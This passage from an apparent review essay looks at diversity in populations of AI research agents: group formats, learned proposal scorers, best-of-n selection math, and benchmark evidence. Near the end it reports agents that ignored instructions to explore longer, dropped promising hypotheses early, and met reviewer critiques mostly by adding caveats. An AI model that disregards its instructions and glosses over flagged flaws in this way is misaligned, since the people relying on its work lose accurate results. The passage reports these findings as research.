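The diversity scores are less clear. Groups with a leader came second, ahead of groups with no roles. Scores calculated within each topic don't settle which of these two was more diverse, because groups with a leader scored 2.29, and the paper's figures for groups without roles imply 1.66 in one comparison and 3.09 in another. The student groups, however, beat the groups with a leader on both measures. Seniority alone doesn't explain that, since senior personas were slightly more diverse than junior ones (3.02 to 2.89) when they talked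 as equals.

Larger groups added little. Going from three agents to seven raised the average score within a topic from 3.09 to 3.32, a gain of 7%. Chen, Tong and colleagues divide the score by group size and report a fall from 1.03 to 0.47 per agent. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because each session produces one proposal regardless of group size. Still, an operator with 21 agents would probably do better with seven groups of three than with three groups of seven, if only because that would produce seven proposals instead of three.

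Mixing models also helped in discussion. When groups combined DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the within-topic score for experts from different fields rose from 2.20 to 2.94. Student groups showed no gain in a test on five topics, but across all 20 topics their score rose from 2.75 to 3.40.

### Writing alone before talking

An agent that reads another agent's message before writing its own tends to continue in the same direction, so fixation spreads from one agent to the next. The nominal group technique, developed for human meetings, tries to prevent this by having everyone write alone first. When agents did this, their discussions started with more varied ideas than ordinary discussions did.

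The variety gained by writing alone first didn't last. Among senior personas, groups that wrote alone first ended with a lower score than groups whose members saw every message from the start (2.67 compared with 3.13), and this held for all 20 topics. Among student personas, there was almost no difference. With GPT-5.1, groups that wrote alone first scored 2.53, below groups with fully shared discussion (2.82) but well above groups using the paper's standard discussion format (1.66).

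One possible reason is that each group still had to agree on a single proposal. Suppose, as before, that a model proposes four directions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first agent to speak sets the direction, the proposals from many groups are as spread out as the model's own ideas, at 2.6 effective directions. If instead three agents write alone and the group adopts the most common direction, breaking ties at random, the vote usually removes the rarer directions that appear in the drafts. The group then chooses the favorite 83% of the time, and the spread across groups falls to 1.9 effective directions.

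An operator who separates agents should therefore keep what each one wrote. Each first draft could become a separate proposal, and agents could discuss the drafts to improve them instead of merging them. Later contact can also erase the differences, as the shared leaderboard probably did in the jailbreak experiment.

### Discarding weak proposals with a learned scorer

A large population produces more proposals than anyone can test. Xu and colleagues, whose agents generated ideas from limited information, trained a language model to discard some proposals before testing. The model takes the task and a proposed program as input and returns a single score. They trained it on 40,733 earlier proposals for the same 12 tasks, each with its measured result.

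The training doesn't require the model to predict those results. Instead, it pairs proposals from the top 5% by utility with others chosen at random, and penalizes the model when the top proposal fails to score well above the ordinary one:

loss = Σ log(1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j))), over pairs of a top proposal i and an ordinary proposal j

Here s is the model's score and log is the natural logarithm. A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the top proposal scores 2 points higher than the ordinary one, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The order of the ordinary proposals doesn't affect the loss, so training concentrates on keeping the top proposals from being thrown away.

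The researchers then scored 5,783 new proposals and discarded the lower half. The remaining half contained 82% of the top 5% by utility and 79% of the top 5% by creativity. Random selection would have kept about 50% of each. Four kinds of prompted judge kept fewer of the top proposals, and showing a judge the results of four similar proposals gave no significant improvement. A model trained to predict each result did better than many of the prompted judges but worse than the model trained on pairs.

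Discarding weak proposals is easier than finding the best one because the gap in quality between weak and strong proposals is larger than the gap between the best few. Suppose a judge's score for each proposal has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The judge will rank two proposals correctly 88% of the time if their true utilities differ by 0.5, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.05, as the best two might.

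The scorer had about seven tested proposals to learn from for every one it screened, and few research questions have such a record. Xu and colleagues don't report how varied the surviving half was. The 79% for creativity suggests that the scorer doesn't simply reject unusual ideas, but past results may be a poor guide to a direction that nobody has tried.

They also added limited information and screening to SimpleTES, an existing program-search system. Final scores rose on all five tasks tested, for example from 0.629 to 0.679 in anomaly detection and from 0.906 to 0.918 in ranking genes. However, the comparison counts only the tests run during the search, not the 40,733 earlier results used to build the screening scorer. Limited information alone, which doesn't need those earlier results, also improved the final score on both tasks where they tested it. This is better evidence that breadth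 improves results than their comparison of prompts.

### How people choose from a varied set

People can also narrow a set of ideas when they choose from it. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, showed 50 people sets of eight posters and asked which one they liked most. The researchers made the posters by hand rather than with AI so they could place each one on a scale from sparse to busy. The varied sets covered the whole scale, while the uniform sets stayed near its middle. Two posters in each set counted as central.

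People picked a central poster 56% of the time from the varied sets and 34% from the uniform sets, compared with 25% by chance. However, the uniform sets contained two more posters at the middle of the scale that weren't counted as central. If people chose those as often as the two that were counted, the figure for uniform sets would be 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Much of the gap between 56% and 34% could therefore come from which posters were counted. The preference for the center in varied sets is more certain, since people picked central posters at over twice the chance rate.

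Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an average impression of designs they see together, which draws them towards the middle. But people may also avoid extremes on purpose, or the middle posters may have looked better than very bare or very crowded ones.

Even if the same thing happens with research proposals, it wouldn't necessarily remove most of the variety. If 56% of choices fall on two posters and the rest are spread evenly over the other six, the effective number of posters is still 6.4 out of eight. An operator could reduce the problem by asking people to pick one proposal from each direction instead of a favorite from the whole pool.

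### When a wider range of ideas pays off

Suppose an operator tests ten different proposals and keeps the best. If their quality follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best one should reach about:

μ + 1.54σ

The number 1.54 applies to ten different proposals. It falls to 0.85 for three and rises to 2.51 for 100, so ten agents that propose only three different ideas lose almost half of the gain.

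A narrow population of proposals might have an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, while a wide one has an average of 47 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten proposals should score 57.7 in the narrow population and 62.4 in the wide one, even though the typical proposal in the wide one is worse. The wide population loses this advantage if its average falls below 42.3.

This assumes that the operator can recognize the best proposal. If a judge picks one of the ten, and the judge's scores correlate with true quality at r, the expected quality of the pick is μ + 1.54rσ.

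| Judge's correlation with true quality | Narrow population | Wide population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| 0.5 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| 0.3 | 52.3 | 51.6 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 47.0 |

In this example, the wide population does better only if the correlation is above 0.39. The judge Wang and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.307 with human ratings, so with a similar judge, adding breadth could make the chosen proposal worse.

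Covering more directions is also worth more when many look plausible but few are competitive, according to a mathematical analysis in *AIM* (Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026). If half are competitive, trying ten instead of three raises the chance of including at least one competitive direction from 88% to 99.9%. If only 5% are, the chance rises from 14% to 40%. With a fixed budget, though, each of ten directions gets only 30% of the experiments that each of three would get, so a good direction may fail because agents didn't work on it long enough.

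Cai and colleagues measured this tradeoff on 13 tasks, such as locating the source of groundwater pollution from well readings. On a normalized scale, one long run averaged 0.47, while splitting the same budget among four runs and keeping the best gave 0.54. But on a cryptanalysis task, the long run was clearly better, averaging 155 points compared with 141.

The paper's own method, fork-and-flush, averaged 0.78. It starts with four agents and continues with the one that has the best score. At two later points, it copies the current agent's files to four new agents with empty chat histories and again continues with the best. In a test on 11 of the tasks, clearing the history without branching raised the average from 0.45 to 0.55, branching without clearing it raised the average to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. These agents varied only by chance. A program scored their work, so selection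 was much better than it would be for most research proposals.

### Diversity and results in machine-learning competitions

MLE-bench is a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions in which an agent earns a medal if its score would have ranked high enough among the human entrants. In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) analyzed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench tasks by agents built on six models. They measured diversity as the entropy of the types of machine-learning model that an agent planned to train in its initial ideas (at most five).

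Agents with more varied plans generally won more medals, but the results fell into two clusters. Agents running on o3 and two gpt-oss models planned an average of 3.5 different types and did well, while those running on Llama Maverick, Devstral and CWM planned 2.8 and did worse. A stronger model may know more methods and also write better code, so the correlation could appear even if variety didn't affect the results.

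*Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on investment research, has the same weakness. Across 28 runs, agents whose trading signals were less alike within a round tended to score higher (a rank correlation of −0.43 between similarity and score). Two GPT models had the most varied signals and the most signals accepted. But the benchmark rejects signals too closely correlated with those already accepted, so variety raises the score partly by design.

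To test cause and effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the prompt. Agents running on DeepSeek R1 attempted 22 of the competitions ten times each, using two search methods. The normal prompt asked for different ideas and told the agent to start with a simple solution and try more complex ones later. The low-diversity prompt removed both instructions and asked for ideas similar to earlier ones. With the low-diversity prompt, the share of competitions in which an agent planned no more than two types of model rose from 40% to 70%.

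The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with the other. The share that produced any valid entry fell from 98% to 92% and 90%.

About half of the lost medals came from two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The low-diversity agents kept trying to use a language model called T5 and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. In these competitions, variety helped because it protected agents against plans they couldn't carry out. That benefit should shrink as agents get better at coding, though having several plans would still help when some are based on a wrong assumption.

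The experiment is good evidence that making an agent repeat itself hurts its results. The effect may not come from diversity alone, because the low-diversity prompt also removed the advice to start simple. The researchers compared an agent's normal variety with less of it and added no variation from outside the model, so the result doesn't show how much an operator would gain by raising variety above the normal level.

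### Settling on an approach too early

An agent can also have varied ideas and drop them before testing them fairly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, although they found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

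One agent, studying how to control a language model's personality, planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It got some positive results from the first method, ignored the other two, and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent was looking for a way to detect when new data differ from the data a model learned from. It considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With more than 100 hours left, it decided to argue that no such method existed.

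Both agents had instructions to explore for longer, but they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes on the second question. This is a small sample, but it suggests that more starting ideas won't help much if the agent rejects good ones on weak evidence.

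Narrowing the search early can be reasonable, since the first experiments often bring the largest gains. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. The paper calls this quarter the exploratory phase, but the variety of methods fell only slightly afterwards, so the early gains may have come from easy improvements rather than exploration.

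The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied usually began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so after a weak first test they dropped the idea with the most potential. A population could protect such ideas by assigning each hypothesis to a different agent, with a minimum budget and a description of what evidence would justify giving it up. If one agent then rejected its hypothesis too hastily, only that line of work would end, not the whole project.
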